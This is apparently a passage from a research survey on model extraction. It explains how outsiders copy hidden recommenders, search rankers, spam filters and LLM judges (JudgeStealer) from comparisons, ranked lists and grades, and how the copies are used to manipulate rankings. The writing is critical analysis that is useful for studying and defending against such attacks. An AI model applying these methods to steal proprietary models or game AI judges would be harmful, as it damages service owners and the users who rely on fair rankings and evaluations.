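If each answer is correct with a fixed probability p above one half, repeating each comparison and taking the majority answer preserves these rates. The number of comparisons needed by Saha and colleagues' 2021 method is proportional to 1/(p − ½)², so it needs 25 times as many when the model is right 60 percent of the time as when it is always right.

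The search is harder under the Bradley–Terry model, because the outsider keeps comparing inputs that are nearly tied. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) covers almost any smooth curve from score differences to win rates, and the outsider doesn't need to know the exact curve. The number of comparisons depends on how steeply the curve leaves the 50 percent mark. If the advantage over a coin flip grows like the pth power of the score gap, the paper's method needs on the order of 1/ε^(4p) comparisons for a smooth convex function and 1/ε^(2p) for a strongly convex one. For Bradley–Terry p is 1, so ten times the accuracy takes 10,000 times as many comparisons for a smooth convex function and 100 times as many for a strongly convex one. Strong convexity helps this much because it rules out long, nearly flat valleys.

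Such noise lets the outsider tell whether the slope is steeper at one input than at another, which exact answers don't reveal. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, show that the win rates reveal the gradient multiplied by a fixed positive number, γ, which depends on the noise. The outsider can't find γ itself, but it is the same at every input, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

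To estimate a slope, the outsider has to compare x with an input a distance h away many times, because each answer is close to a coin flip. Dividing an answer by h to get a slope magnifies its randomness to about 1/h. Averaging N answers reduces this to 1/(h√N), so an error of ε requires N to be about 1/(h²ε²). But h also has to be small, because the curvature biases the estimate by an amount proportional to h. Setting h to ε makes N grow like 1/ε⁴. If the curvature changes smoothly, the bias shrinks to about h², so the outsider can use a larger step of √ε, and N grows like 1/ε³.

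Including the dependence on the dimension d, Chen and colleagues get d²/ε⁴ and d²/ε³, and they prove that no comparison-based method can improve on either. With exact answers, the number of extra comparisons needed for each further digit of accuracy in the direction is proportional to d.

The paper also describes a case where exact comparisons can't show whether a change raises the average score, however many queries are made. In one recommender with two kinds of user, raising some feature of a film by one point adds 3 to its score for the first kind and subtracts 1 for the second, so the change helps on average. In another, it adds 1 for the first kind and subtracts 3 for the second, so it hurts on average. Exact comparisons give identical answers in both cases because the first kind of user always prefers the changed film and the second kind never does. If the answers instead follow a smooth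 curve such as Bradley–Terry, the win rates reflect the strength of each preference, and their average indicates a definite direction.

### Choosing the best combination

Some inputs can't change smoothly. Suppose a hidden model ranks bundles of newsletter articles by adding up hidden weights, one for each article. Fifty articles can form up to 2⁵⁰ bundles, or about 10¹⁵, and a simple knockout tournament would need almost as many comparisons.

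If any ten articles make an acceptable bundle, the outsider can rank individual articles by swapping one for another and seeing which bundle wins. Ranking is harder if the rules allow only certain combinations, because the outsider may be unable to isolate any single article.

Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, prove that this hardly matters for the number of queries. For n elements and any family F of allowed subsets, the outsider can find the best subset with on the order of

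n · log²n · log|F|

comparisons, where |F| is the number of subsets allowed. There are at most 2ⁿ subsets, so the count is about n², apart from logarithmic factors. For 50 articles, n² is 2,500, and the logarithms raise it to about 80,000 before constants.

The outsider saves queries by inferring some answers from earlier ones. If the bundle {a, b} beats {a, c}, then b has a higher weight than c. If {c, d} beats {c, e}, then d has a higher weight than e. Adding the two inequalities shows that {b, d} must beat {c, e}, without a query. The *conic dimension* of a family measures how many bundles the outsider can collect before such sums start to determine the results of new comparisons. The name refers to the cone of inequalities formed by adding positive multiples of known ones.

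If the conic dimension is k, the outsider needs on the order of k · log k · log|F| comparisons. They sort a random sample of roughly k bundles, which takes about k log k comparisons, and use the resulting order to rule out a good share of the remaining bundles. They then repeat the process with the bundles that are left. For subsets of n elements, k is at most about n log n, which gives the bound above.

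In each round of inference, the outsider may have to check every remaining bundle on their own computer. With 100 elements, the number of queries is on the order of 10,000, but there can be 10³⁰ bundles to check. A general shortcut is unlikely to exist, because the allowed bundles can encode *NP-hard* problems, for which nobody knows a fast method that always works. The outsider may therefore have enough answers to determine the best input but be unable to work out which input it is.

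In practice, computing time may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out that modern software routinely solves large instances of NP-hard problems, and that leading solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. A service's query limits don't restrict this computation.

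Copying the whole ranking also takes few comparisons when the hidden weights are whole numbers between −B and B. About nB log(nB) comparisons are enough to sort every allowed subset, or on the order of 60,000 for n = 1,000 elements and B = 5. This works because many subsets tie, and comparisons in this setting reveal ties, each of which gives an equation in the weights.

### Finding a weak point in a network

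Cohen-Addad and colleagues also study networks, where the difference between finding the optimum and copying the function is clearer. A network is a set of points, some joined by links. A *cut* divides the points into two groups, and its size is the number of links between the groups. The outsider can't see the links, but can name two cuts and learn which is larger. The goal is to find the smallest cut.

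For a network of V points whose links all count equally, finding a near-best input takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to V. If the outsider adds a point v to a group S, the cut gains v's links to points outside S and loses those to points inside. Comparing the cut before and after therefore shows whether more than half of v's links lead into S. The outsider then adds other points to S one at a time, repeating the comparison for v after each. When the result changes, the point just added must be one of v's neighbours.

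The outsider can recover every link by repeating this, using at most about V² comparisons. The only exceptions are networks of two or three points that have either every possible link or none. In a triangle, every cut has size 2, and in three unconnected points, every cut has size 0, so every comparison in either network is a tie.

Full recovery becomes impossible when links have different weights. If no two cuts in a network weigh the same, adding a new link that weighs less than the smallest difference between any two cuts can't change their order. The networks with and without the link therefore give identical answers to every query, although they aren't scaled versions of each other.

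The outsider can still find the smallest cut, because the general theorem applies to any weights. For cuts, the number of comparisons it gives grows roughly like V³. The queries have to depend on earlier answers, since a list fixed in advance would have to be exponentially long in the worst case, as Cohen-Addad and colleagues show. They give fast algorithms for weighted networks only in special cases, such as when the points' total link weights take only a few different values.

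### Getting past a classifier without copying it

Finding a near-best input and copying the hidden model also take different numbers of queries when the model returns a decision instead of a comparison. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied senders who want to get a message past a spam filter while changing it as little as possible. Each change carries a penalty, and the sender looks for an accepted message whose total penalty is close to the minimum.

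For a linear filter with d adjustable numerical features, finding a near-best input is close to extracting the model. A binary search between an accepted and a rejected input finds a point on the boundary, and similar searches in each feature give the ratios of the weights. If the goal is to minimize a weighted sum of the sizes of the changes, the best way across the boundary is to change only the feature that has the most effect on the filter's score per unit added to that sum. This takes on the order of d binary searches.

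Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed in 2012 that the sender often doesn't need to learn the boundary. Suppose the rejected inputs form a *convex* region, meaning that a straight line between two rejected inputs never leaves it. If all d features count equally, the messages whose total change is at most C form a diamond-shaped region around the original message. Each of its 2d corners puts the entire change into one feature. If the filter rejects all the corners, it must reject everything between them too, so no accepted message has a total change of less than C. If it accepts a corner, the sender has an accepted message with a total change of C.

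A binary search over C then finds the minimum cost. With 64 features, a minimum between 1 and 1,000, and a tolerance of 1 percent, the search tries ten values of C and uses at most 1,280 queries. The boundary of the region could be far too complicated to copy with so few queries. The argument depends on how the sender measures cost, though. If cost is straight-line distance, the diamond becomes a ball, which has no corners, and a few rejected inputs no longer guarantee that the filter rejects everything else in the ball.

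### Where real rankers break the assumptions

Most of these bounds assume that the score is convex, which comparisons can't confirm because they reveal only the order of the inputs. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) gives three functions that order all inputs identically, though only one is convex. A comparison-based search takes the same path on all three, so it can succeed on a non-convex score if some convex function orders the inputs the same way.

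A neural network's score need not have that property. *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the best input of a non-convex function is NP-hard in the worst case, and aims instead for a *stationary point*, where the slope is close to zero. Such a point may be the best input, a minor peak or a level spot on the way up. The paper's method reaches one in about d²/ε^1.5 comparisons, where ε is now the steepest slope allowed, while an earlier method needs about d/ε². Neither method can identify which visited input is the stationary one, because comparisons don't show the size of the slope, so the outsider can only keep the visited input that beats all the others.

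A step-by-step search also fails if the hidden model has a special rule for a few rare inputs, such as a large bonus for one unusual phrase, because comparing other listings doesn't bring the search closer to those inputs.

The results for bundles assume that each element adds a fixed amount to the score. This assumption fails for a search engine that avoids near-duplicates, because the value of each result depends on the others in the bundle. If a judge's preferences form a cycle, there may be no best input. With three replies in a cycle, the simple knockout picks whichever enters last.

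Free choice of inputs may be the hardest condition to meet. The gradient methods compare inputs that differ by a tiny step in an exact direction, and text rarely allows such steps. Jamieson and colleagues proved their upper bound only for inputs without limits on their values. A seller can change a listing's price and description but not its reviews. The seller may also have only one listing to show at a time, and so see how it ranks against rival products but not against another version of itself. An LLM judge comes closer to what the theory assumes, since it will at least compare any two texts.

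*Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* studies a less demanding method, in which the outsider tries small random changes and keeps those that win the comparison. If an LLM judge is consistent, someone who writes twenty versions of an answer can find the one it ranks highest with 19 comparisons. They don't need a surrogate of the judge to do this, but they won't know how much better an answer could be.

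## How closely have recommender and search rankings been copied?

Theory gives no useful bound on the number of queries needed to copy the neural networks behind most recommenders and search engines, so the evidence comes from experiments. Most measure *top-ten agreement*, the overlap between the hidden model's top-ten list and the surrogate's. For recommenders that predict a user's next click, experiments that sent 5,000 made-up click histories report average agreement between about 45 and 70 percent. Two random top-ten lists from a catalogue of 3,416 films would share about 0.3 percent of their items on average.

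### Turning lists into a surrogate

Most of these experiments follow a procedure that Yue and colleagues introduced in 2021:

1. Make up a user's click history.
2. Send it to the hidden model and record the 100 items that it recommends after each click.
3. Train a surrogate to score items so that its ranking matches the recorded lists.
4. Compare the two models' lists for real users.

Step 3 needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the surrogate's scores fit the recorded lists and that training tries to reduce. The lists contain no scores to match, so the loss has to work from the order alone. Let s₁, …, s_k be the surrogate's scores for the k listed items, in the hidden model's order, and let u₁, …, u_k be its scores for k unlisted items picked at random. The loss is

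L = 1/(k − 1) · Σ max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + 1/k · Σ max(0, uᵢ − sᵢ + λ₂),

where the first sum runs over the k − 1 neighbouring pairs in the list and the second over all k listed items. The first part is zero when every listed item outscores the next one by at least λ₁. The second is zero when every listed item outscores its unlisted partner by at least λ₂.

Suppose the hidden model's list is A, B, C, and the unlisted items are X, Y and Z. The margins are λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the values Yue and colleagues used for computer games.

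| Required order | Surrogate's scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 2.0 and 2.2 | 2.2 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| B above C | 2.2 and 0.5 | 0 |
| A above X | 2.0 and 0.4 | 0 |
| B above Y | 2.2 and 1.0 | 0 |
| C above Z | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.4 |

The loss is 0.7/2 + 1.4/3, or about 0.82. Training raises the scores of A and C and lowers those of B and Z. Every penalty is zero once the scores reach 2.6 for A, 2.0 for B, 1.4 for C and 0.3 for Z.

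Comparing each item with the next is enough to order the whole list. But the gaps between the surrogate's scores mean little, because the loss applies the same margin between first and second place as between 99th and 100th, whatever the hidden model's scores are.

### Random and model-generated histories

Yue and colleagues trained hidden models on three public data sets of MovieLens film ratings, Steam game reviews and Amazon beauty product reviews. They used three kinds of recommender. NARM is a recurrent network, which reads a history one click at a time. SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers, the type of network that language models use. SASRec uses only earlier clicks, while BERT4Rec learns by filling in missing clicks from those before and after them. Each surrogate had the same architecture as its hidden model.

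The query budget was 5,000 histories for each hidden model, but the model returned a new list after each click. Histories were 200 clicks long for films and 50 for games and beauty products, so the outsider received nearly a million lists for films and about 250,000 for each of the other two.

The simplest way to make up a history is to pick items at random. Yue and colleagues also used the hidden model to generate histories, by starting with a random item, asking for recommendations, picking one as the next click, and repeating. The table shows top-ten agreement in percent, first with random histories and then with model-generated ones.

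| Data set | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60.5 → 74.7 | 51.6 → 66.2 | 48.8 → 59.3 |
| Games | 64.2 → 72.2 | 55.6 → 70.2 | 49.0 → 66.7 |
| Beauty products | 51.1 → 42.5 | 21.3 → 35.7 | 4.3 → 29.1 |

On average, model-generated histories raised agreement from 45.2 to 57.4 percent, but they did not always make the surrogate a better recommender. The first section described a surrogate of the BERT4Rec games model that chose the same top game as the hidden model only 19.9 percent of the time. Model-generated histories raised that figure to 70.8 percent, but the surrogate then placed the game a user turned to next in its top ten less often, 79.3 percent of the time instead of 83.8 percent.

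Recommenders for beauty products were the hardest to copy. The data set has 54,542 products and an average of only nine reviews per user. When Yue and colleagues raised the minimum number of reviews per user and product from five to eight, agreement for SASRec rose from 65.1 to 79.1 percent. They attribute this to denser data, but the filter also shrinks the catalogue, which could make copying easier too.

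Model-generated histories also have a weakness with large catalogues, because they leave out any product that never appears in the hidden model's recommendations. Random histories don't have this problem, since 250,000 random clicks cover each beauty product 4.6 times on average. This may be why they worked better for the NARM beauty model.

Agreement also poorly predicted how useful a surrogate was for a particular purpose. Yue and colleagues used their NARM surrogates to plan manipulations of the hidden models, and compared the results with those of manipulations planned on the hidden models themselves. The film surrogate was 94.8 percent as effective and the game surrogate 66.2 percent, although their top-ten agreement was almost the same.

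### Making the histories more realistic

In *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Liu (2024) assumed that an outsider had some real user data, at most 10 percent of the hidden model's data, and kept the budget of 5,000 histories. They used the real data to learn to predict which recommended item a user would click next, and when a user would ignore the recommendations and choose something else. They used these predictions to guide the made-up histories, and didn't train the surrogate on the real data directly.

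With 10 percent of the data, average agreement was 64.3 percent, compared with 57.0 percent when Zhang and Liu reran the 2021 method. Most of the gain came from two of the nine hidden models, NARM and BERT4Rec for beauty products, which each gained about 24 points. The other seven gained 2.5 points on average. More real data made little difference. For the NARM beauty model, agreement was 61.8 percent with 1 percent of the data and 64.8 percent with 10 percent.

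In *Sim4Rec*, Wang, Su and colleagues used no real data and reduced the query budget to 1,000. They trained a separate model to generate histories, starting with model-generated examples chosen to include fewer popular items and fewer repeats. Then, in a form of adaptive querying, they rewarded it for generating histories on which the surrogate and the hidden model disagreed, and trained the surrogate on those histories.

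When the copy had the same architecture as the target, Wang and colleagues' method reached an average agreement of 56.0 percent over six NARM and SASRec models, compared with 46.6 percent for the 2021 method with the same budget. The difference was largest for the SASRec film model, where the new method reached 72.3 percent and the old one 50.2 percent. Both methods did badly on the SASRec beauty model, at 24.2 and 12.5 percent. Agreement fell by 14.7 points on average when Wang and colleagues left out the first stage of training the generator, and by 6.5 points when they left out the search for disagreements.

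Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4MEA*, had a language model play the user. At each step, GPT-4o-mini received the hidden model's recommendations in shuffled order, a selection of its own earlier clicks and a summary of its tastes, and chose what to click next. They shuffled the recommendations because the language model made 70 percent of its choices from the first 30 of 100 items, even when the items were random. They also added enough random clicks to cover about 90 percent of the catalogue, which takes about 126,000 clicks for the beauty products.

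Their tests used 5,000 histories and replaced the film data with Amazon reviews of video games. The table shows top-ten agreement averaged over nine hidden models.

| Histories | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Model-generated, as in 2021 | 56.5% |
| Chosen by the language model, without added random clicks | 59.5% |
| Random only | 62.7% |
| Chosen by the language model, with added random clicks | 69.7% |
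| Real users' histories | 71.4% |

The language model made much less difference than the random clicks. Replacing the 2021 method's random choices from the list with the language model's choices added 3 points, and using random clicks to cover the catalogue added another 10. A mixture of random and model-generated histories might do nearly as well without a language model. For the BERT4Rec models of beauty products and video games, random histories alone beat the full method.

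The last row suggests that more realistic histories can add little. Even when the outsider sent real histories, nearly three in ten items in the top-ten lists differed. Real histories don't set a strict upper limit, because the language model's histories gave better results for all three NARM models. Real histories in these data sets are short, and a short history produces few lists.

The method is cheap. Attacking one beauty-product model used 102 million tokens and cost $7.69 when the language model picked five items at a time, or about $38 when it picked one. Three small open models did almost as well as GPT-4o-mini, reaching 60.3 to 63.4 percent agreement on a target where GPT-4o-mini reached 63.9 percent.

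### Getting more out of each list

Zhang and Liu kept the recorded lists but changed the loss, adding a penalty for items that the surrogate ranked much too high or too low. With ordinary model-generated histories, this raised average agreement only from 57.0 to 58.1 percent.

Wang and colleagues replaced the margins with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a list as a series of draws. In the earlier example, the first draw chooses A from all six items, the second B from the remaining five, and the third C from the remaining four. An item's chance at each draw is proportional to the exponential of its score. The surrogate's original scores give the list A, B, C a probability of about 3 percent, and the corrected scores raise it to about 8 percent. The margin loss is already zero at the corrected scores, but the Plackett–Luce loss keeps pushing the scores further apart.

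In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods lose information by treating a list as a bare order. Users pay more attention to the top of a list, so a surrogate should learn how much each position matters. Their method gives position j the value

v(j) = α^(j−1),

with α between 0 and 1, and turns these values into probabilities, so that position j gets a share proportional to exp(v(j)/τ). Training then pulls the surrogate's own distribution over the listed items towards these shares, while keeping the margin loss as a second term.

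Because the values depend only on position, they don't recover any information missing from the list. A list in which the first item scored barely higher than the second gets the same values as one in which it scored far higher. The values reflect an assumption about which positions matter, and they may still help if they focus the surrogate's training on the right ones.

At the best setting, α = 0.97, with the paper's temperature of τ = 0.5, first place gets 1.6 times the share of tenth place and 6.7 times that of hundredth place. At α = 0.7, first place gets 6.8 times the share of tenth place, and agreement was lower. The method seems to work better when it spreads the differences over the whole list than when it concentrates them at the top, which fits poorly with the idea that it succeeds by imitating users' attention.

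Average agreement over the nine hidden models was 62.7 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for the 2021 method. But in four of the nine tests, all the figures for the 2021 method match to three decimal places those that Yue and colleagues published, even though the hidden models' accuracy differs, so the new and old surrogates seem to be copies of different hidden models. In a fifth test, three of the four figures match, but the fourth, top-ten agreement, is 60.7 percent instead of the published 66.7 percent. Using the published figure would halve the improvement in that test.

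### Choosing the surrogate's architecture

The outsider may not know the hidden model's architecture, and using a different one for the surrogate can reduce agreement between the two. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, average agreement fell from 56.0 percent with matching architectures to 48.8 percent when a NARM surrogate copied a SASRec model or vice versa. Zhao and colleagues also got their best results with matching architectures.

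A mismatch between the surrogate's architecture and the hidden model's matters less with some surrogates than with others. When Yue and colleagues tried every combination of architectures, NARM surrogates averaged 59.7 percent agreement with the hidden model, SASRec surrogates 54.8 percent and BERT4Rec surrogates 47.1 percent. An outsider who doesn't know the hidden model's architecture would do best with NARM, the oldest of the three designs.

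In *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) recommend a different surrogate, one that uses graph convolutions to describe each user through the items they have chosen and each item through the users who chose it. They argue that such surrogates are less likely to learn accidental patterns in made-up data (overfitting). They report a 17.4 percent improvement over methods that need real data when the hidden model is LightGCN, which is also a graph-based recommender. Matching the hidden model's architecture may have helped, as it did for the other architectures. The percentage improvement can't be compared with the agreement figures above without the underlying scores.

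### Why the figures don't add up to a trend

The rise from 57 to 70 percent between the earlier and later results does not show that extraction has improved, as can be seen from the table's last column, which gives the result for the 2021 method in the same paper.

| Study | Histories sent | Average agreement | 2021 method in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 5,000 | 57.4% | 57.4% |
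| Zhang and Liu | 5,000, plus 10% of the real data | 64.3% | 57.0% |
| Wang and colleagues (six models) | 1,000 | 56.0% | 46.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues (video games replace films) | 5,000 | 69.7% | 56.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | 62.7% | 57.4%, partly matching figures published in 2021 |

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the papers use different hidden models. Results can differ widely even when the data set, architecture, method and budget are nominally the same. Sending 5,000 random histories to a BERT4Rec model trained on beauty data gave 4.3 percent agreement in Yue and colleagues' experiment, 5.1 percent in Zhang and Liu's, and 70.1 percent in Zhao and colleagues'. For SASRec on the same data, model-generated histories gave 35.7, 36.1 and 59.7 percent, in the same order.

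The hidden models may have learned different things, which could partly explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues' SASRec beauty model put the user's next product in its top ten 44.1 percent of the time, against 49.4 percent for Yue and colleagues' model. A recommender that shows nearly everyone the same popular products is easier to copy than a more personalised one. Differences in training the surrogate could also matter. The 66-point gap between two runs of the same simple method is much larger than any average improvement these papers claim.

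Some papers, such as *BAHSD* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), mainly report how accurate the surrogate's recommendations are, not how closely they agree with the hidden model's. One surrogate in *BAHSD* put the user's next beauty product in its top ten 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.3 percent for the SASRec model it learned from. That is a good result for someone who wants a recommender, but it isn't evidence of a closer copy. The hidden models in *BAHSD* also return a score for every item in the catalogue, which gives the outsider far more information than a list of 100.

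### Copying a search ranker

*Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes copying search rankers using only the rankers' result lists. The hidden models were versions of BERT and MiniLM, two fairly small language models, that had been trained to rank passages.

The method turned each result list into triples, each containing the search query, a passage from the list, and another passage that ranked lower. A list of ten results gives 45 triples. The team also added a copy of each triple with the passages swapped, labelled as the wrong order, so that the surrogate couldn't succeed by always choosing the first passage. The surrogate, another BERT model, read the query and both passages together and predicted which passage the hidden model would rank higher. It needed no relevance scores and was trained on the same kind of answer that comparison queries give.

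The surrogate and the hidden model had 77.2 percent of their top ten passages in common. The surrogate was also almost as accurate, scoring 89.9 to the hidden model's 90.1 on a standard test where 100 means that the first result is always relevant. Liu and colleagues then used the surrogate to manipulate the hidden model's rankings, and moved nearly 40 percent of passages from around 1,000th place into the top 100.

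The 77.2 percent is higher than most of the figures for recommenders, but the search surrogate started from BERT, which was already trained on a large amount of text, and relevance depends largely on what a text says. Two good search rankers would agree on many results even if neither had copied the other. A recommender surrogate of the kind Yue and colleagues trained starts with only item numbers, so it has to learn from the lists which products go together. To find out how much the triples contributed, one would have to subtract the agreement that a ranker trained only on public data reaches with the target.

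Liu and colleagues also considered an outsider who had a small part of the original training data. We can't tell from the 2022 result whether later rerankers built on much larger language models would be harder to imitate with a model of BERT's size, or easier if the outsider starts from a similar large model.

### From research models to live services

The hidden models in the recommender experiments were small networks that the researchers trained themselves. Yue and colleagues' models had only one or two main layers. A commercial recommender may combine several models and use the time of day, the user's location and what is in stock. An outsider who sees only the final list would have to copy all of this at once.

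The experiments also let the outsider submit any history. A shop usually builds a user's history from activity on an account, so sending 5,000 histories of 50 clicks could require 250,000 clicks on thousands of accounts. Counting each history as one query hides this effort. If the service counted every list as a query instead, Yue and colleagues' film experiment would need nearly a million queries.

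The experiments used a fixed, fully known catalogue, and Zhao and colleagues' outsider could also see every item's title and category. A live shop adds and removes products, and a surrogate that learns one score per item number can't rank a product it has never seen. The hidden models also didn't change during the experiments, and none of the models behind the agreement figures above had a defence such as Gradient-based Ranking Optimization. If a live service inserted advertisements or changed its lists to test new designs, the surrogate would learn those changes as if they were preferences.

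A list of 100 items is longer than many services show at once. Zhao and colleagues varied the length from 10 to 200 for one beauty-product model and found that longer lists produced closer copies. Zhang and Liu found only a modest improvement with length, and their method still worked with lists of 50. An outsider who sees ten items at a time could collect more pages, if the service provides them, but would need more queries.

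Other differences would help a real outsider. A rival shop already has its own customers' histories, which may resemble those of the hidden model's users more closely than any used in the data-free experiments. It may also need only part of the catalogue, such as how the hidden model ranks 200 competing products. It could then concentrate its queries on the histories that lead to those products, and average agreement over all users would be the wrong measure of its success.

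## How closely have LLM judges and reward models been copied?

A surrogate of an LLM judge starts with an advantage over a surrogate of a recommender, because the surrogate is itself a language model that can already tell good replies from bad ones to some extent. Sun and colleagues describe JudgeStealer as the first extraction method aimed at judges. Their surrogates had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and picked the same winner as the hidden judge in 74 to 87 percent of pairs. Where they state the query budget, it was 600.

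The hidden models were four LLM judges and one reward model, UniRRM, which has 8 billion parameters. Two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are available only as services. The other two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, have public weights, but the attack didn't use those weights. The surrogates were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

The questions came from Alpaca and GPT4All, two public collections of instructions. For each question, Sun and colleagues picked three models at random from a pool of 25 and collected one reply from each. The judges could grade a reply from 1 to 10, name the better of two replies, or rank all three. Comparisons and rankings could include ties.

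### Deriving comparisons from grades

JudgeStealer queries the hidden judge only for grades, then derives comparisons and rankings from them on the outsider's own computer. For example, if the judge grades four replies to the same question as A = 9, B = 7, C = 7 and D = 4, those four queries yield six comparisons.

| Pair | Grades | Derived verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 and 7 | A wins |
| A and C | 9 and 7 | A wins |
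| A and D | 9 and 4 | A wins |
| B and C | 7 and 7 | Tie |
| B and D | 7 and 4 | B wins |
| C and D | 7 and 4 | C wins |

The grades also give a full ranking, with A first, B and C tied, and D last. n grades yield n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues used three replies per question, for which three grades yield three comparisons and one ranking. Asking for each grade, each comparison and the ranking separately would take seven queries.

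The derived verdicts are useful only if they match what the judge would have said when asked directly. Averaged over the judges tested, comparisons and rankings derived from grades each matched their direct counterparts 88.7 percent of the time. Direct comparisons and direct rankings agreed 95.0 percent of the time.

Agreement was lower for small judges and rose with size within the Qwen3 family, to nearly 90 percent for Qwen3-235B, so this shortcut works best for the judges most worth copying.

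The figures also suggest that an outsider who doesn't need grades could ask for rankings instead. A ranking of three replies contains three comparisons, so 600 ranking queries would yield 1,800 comparisons that match direct ones about 95 percent of the time. 600 grades yield 600 comparisons, which match less often. Sun and colleagues didn't test this strategy because they wanted a surrogate that could also grade.

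### Choosing replies and training the surrogate

The attack uses adaptive querying. It starts with 80 random questions, whose 240 replies the hidden judge grades. It then adds 20 questions at a time, chosen from 100 random candidates by a weighted sum of three signals:

- *Diversity* is the distance in meaning between a question with its replies and the nearest one already chosen. The method first drops the most isolated 10 percent of candidates, which may be oddities.
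- *Uncertainty* is how widely the surrogate spreads its probability over the ten possible grades.
- *Bias* is how much the surrogate's grade rises when a meaningless opening makes a reply longer, and how much its comparisons change when two replies swap places.

Diversity and bias have equal weight, and uncertainty has a quarter as much. The surrogate trains on the new grades after each batch, so the next choice reflects what it has learned.

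An ordinary classifier would treat the ten grades as unrelated categories. If the judge gave a 7, predicting 8 would be as wrong as predicting 1. JudgeStealer softens the target with a bell curve centred on the judge's grade y:

target = (1 − λ) · (all probability on y) + λ · (bell curve around y).

With the starting value λ = 0.1, a grade of 7 becomes a target distribution of about 94 percent for 7, 2.4 percent each for 6 and 8, and 0.5 percent each for 5 and 9. Training now penalizes the surrogate less for predicting a grade close to 7 than for predicting one far from it.

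When the queries run out, the surrogate trains on the derived comparisons and then on the derived rankings. This can overwrite what it learned about grading, so a final round mixes grading, comparison and ranking data. With 600 queries and Qwen3-1.7B as the surrogate, the whole process took 66 minutes.

### Results by target

Sun and colleagues compared JudgeStealer with a simple alternative that sends random grading, comparison and ranking queries and trains on the answers. The table shows how often the Qwen3-1.7B surrogate agreed with the hidden judge, in percent, first with random querying and then with JudgeStealer.

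| Hidden judge | Questions | Grade within one point | Same verdict on a pair | Same order of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Alpaca | 48.7 → 59.1 | 56.3 → 77.1 | 63.0 → 63.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT4All | 38.4 → 61.0 | 42.3 → 78.3 | 62.8 → 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Alpaca | 55.7 → 60.0 | 78.9 → 76.2 | 49.6 → 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT4All | 57.7 → 67.0 | 77.2 → 81.3 | 64.7 → 60.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alpaca | 62.0 → 67.3 | 82.7 → 83.8 | 59.3 → 62.3 |
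| Qwen3-235B | GPT4All | 57.3 → 64.0 | 79.4 → 85.8 | 70.0 → 71.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Alpaca | 58.7 → 59.3 | 82.6 → 85.0 | 57.7 → 62.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT4All | 56.0 → 73.3 | 82.9 → 87.0 | 70.0 → 71.7 |

The paper's headline figures all come from the last row. Its 73.3 percent "accuracy" for grading counts a grade as correct if it is within one point of the judge's. The surrogate matched the judge's grade exactly 54.0 percent of the time in that row, and between 35 and 50 percent of the time in the other seven.

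The ranking figures look worse than the comparison figures because a ranking counts as correct only if the whole order is right. If a surrogate got each of three pairs right 87 percent of the time, independently, it would get all three right only 66 percent of the time. The 71.7 percent ranking figure is slightly better than that.

JudgeStealer beat random querying in 91 of the 96 measurements across both surrogates, though often by a small margin. On average, it raised agreement on pairwise comparisons by 9.0 points and on the order of three items by 1.4 points. Most of the pairwise gain came from GPT-5.4. For the other three judges, the average pairwise gain was 2.6 points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Alpaca, random querying did better with both surrogates.

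The GPT-5.4 gains look large mainly because random querying did so badly. Its 42.3 percent on GPT4All is no better than chance. But when Sun and colleagues spent all 600 queries on random comparisons, the surrogate reached 75.3 percent on the same data. When the surrogate also learned from GPT-5.4's explanations of its reasoning, random querying reached 87.5 percent and JudgeStealer 88.6 percent. So the low figure probably reflects a surrogate that hadn't learned the task, and doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is hard to copy with random queries.

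An outsider who needs only one kind of answer may do better to ask for it directly. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 600 random comparisons gave 83.2 percent pairwise agreement on Alpaca, compared with 77.1 percent for JudgeStealer. On GPT4All, JudgeStealer did better, with 78.3 percent compared with 75.3 percent for random comparisons. Asking for grades has the advantage that one set of queries produces a surrogate that can do all three tasks reasonably well.

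### Which parts of the method mattered

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using GPT-5.4 and the Qwen3-1.7B surrogate. The table shows percentage agreement, first on Alpaca and then on GPT4All.

| Version | Exact grade | Same verdict on a pair | Same order of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.3, 36.1 | 77.1, 78.3 | 63.4, 63.5 |
| Random choice of questions | 37.4, 34.9 | 75.8, 74.0 | 63.0, 63.4 |
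| No smoothing | 36.5, 35.1 | 76.1, 77.6 | 59.3, 60.2 |
| No final joint training | 27.3, 24.0 | 76.1, 77.2 | 59.6, 58.1 |

The final joint training mattered most, especially for grades. Choosing questions carefully added only 1 to 4 points on pairs and almost nothing on rankings. Even with random questions, JudgeStealer's surrogate did far better on pairs than the 56.3 and 42.3 percent that random querying achieved, so most of that gap must come from how JudgeStealer reuses the grades and trains on them.

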